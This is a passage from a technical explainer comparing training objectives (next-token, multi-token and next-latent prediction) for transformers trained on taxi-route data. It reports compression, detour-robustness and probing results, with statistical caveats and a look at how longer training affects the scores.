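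The theorem guarantees that hₜ keeps enough information, but not that it discards the rest. The full history is a belief state, so a network that stored every token in hₜ would satisfy both conditions without merging AB and BA. The limited size of the vector and the simplicity of ψ may push the network towards a shorter summary, but this has to be tested by experiment. Exact next-token prediction alone also guarantees recovery, so the theorem does not imply that the new objective will improve the scores of an imperfect model.

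### Results on taxi routes

Teoh and colleagues trained four transformers on the random-walk taxi data, one for each objective. The networks have 48 layers, like the original random-walk model, but are about a quarter as wide, with 88 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They trained each network for six passes over the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first.

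Two of the objectives also train the model to predict tokens beyond the next one. *Multi-token prediction* uses extra output layers to predict several future tokens separately, and *joint multi-token prediction* predicts them as a connected sequence.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
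| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

All four scored 100% on the next-token test. The last column estimates how many dimensions the model's final vectors actually use, and a lower number means a more compact representation.

Next-latent prediction scores best or ties for best on every measure. Multi-token prediction also reached 95% on detours, though its compression score was no better than ordinary training's. Joint prediction halved the compression score without making the model less robust to detours. Across these four models, the compression score therefore poorly predicts robustness to detours.

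Teoh and colleagues give no standard errors for these figures. The detour results are all whole percentages, as they would be if each came from 100 trips. If so, the ten-point gap between 85% and 95% would have a standard error of about four points.

The 0.65 for ordinary training can't be compared directly with the original random-walk model's 0.50, because Teoh and colleagues made the test easier as well as training for longer. They used only destinations within 50 moves of the start, whereas the original test allowed up to 100, and compression falls steeply for distant destinations. They reasonably wanted to avoid testing a model's ability to plan trips longer than those in its training data.

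### The same models on the original test

Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on two of these small models and on the large random-walk model, so the scores of all three can be compared.

| Measurement | Large, next token | Small, next token | Small, next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, counting repeats | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
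| Adversarial detours completed | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Map-drawing trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Steps with the wrong intersection strongest | 1.52% | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Next intersections identified by the probing test | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |

With the original mix of destinations, the small ordinary model's compression score drops from 0.65 to 0.523, the same as the large model's, so the apparent gain over the 2024 result came from the easier test.

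The benefit of the new objective also shrinks, from 0.06 to 0.03 on compression and from ten points to one on detours. Both detour tests override the model's choice of turn three quarters of the time, but they choose the forced turns differently. Teoh and colleagues imposed random legal turns, which sometimes lead towards the destination and are what the training data contain. Beckmann and colleagues imposed adversarial turns, which nearly always lead away from the destination. The tests also use different sets of trips. An objective could help with random detours and not adversarial ones, but the ten-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

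In one comparison, Beckmann and colleagues tested the large model on about 1,900 compression pairs and 1,000 detour trips. At those sample sizes, the difference of 0.03 in compression is about two standard errors, and the one-point difference in detours could easily be due to chance.

The new objective has a clearer effect inside the network. The next-latent model represents the wrong intersection less than half as often as the small ordinary model, and the probing test finds the correct next intersection in 94.8% of cases instead of 81.9%. This fits the objective, since predicting the next internal state after a turn requires information about where the street leads. But the probing test closely resembles the training task. Both use a small added component to compute the next state from the current one, so the next-latent model has already been trained to make this computation easy. The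 steering test adds no such component, and in that test the correct intersection was among the top five for only 17.5% of streets, compared with 39.7% for the small ordinary model. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probing test more because the steering test supplies only one past position, while the network normally uses several.

### How much longer training helps

The small ordinary model completes more detours than the large one, but the two differ in both width and training length. Teoh and colleagues found that extra width made a negligible difference, which suggests that the extra training is responsible. Beckmann and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained another copy of the small ordinary model and tested it during training, keeping the data, network and objective the same.

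| Training steps | Compression | Detours completed | Map-drawing trips without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.404 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.000 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.081 | 29.0% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 0.329 | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.484 | 77.0% | 95.0% |

One pass over the data takes roughly 70,000 steps. From about two thirds of the way through the first pass to the end of the run, more than four passes in, compression rose by 0.155 and detour success by 17.5 points. Both gains are several times larger than those from next-latent prediction on the same tests, though they come from a single run and some of the improvement came before the first pass ended.

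After 200 training steps, the model could produce hardly any legal routes, yet it passed 40% of the compression pairs because it often accepted the same wrong continuations after both prefixes. It behaved somewhat like the uniform guesser. A rising compression score indicates progress only if the model's routes are mostly legal.

The choice of routes still made the largest difference on the original tests, where both shortest-path models did far worse than every fully trained random-walk model. But these models also differed in how many routes they were trained on and how similar those routes were to the test, so the gap can't be attributed to the kind of route alone. The two small models differ only in their training objective, which had a small effect. Beckmann and colleagues expect that better data could bring further gains, such as data with more moments late in long rides when the destination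 is still far away. Most illegal turns on the map-drawing trips occur at such moments.
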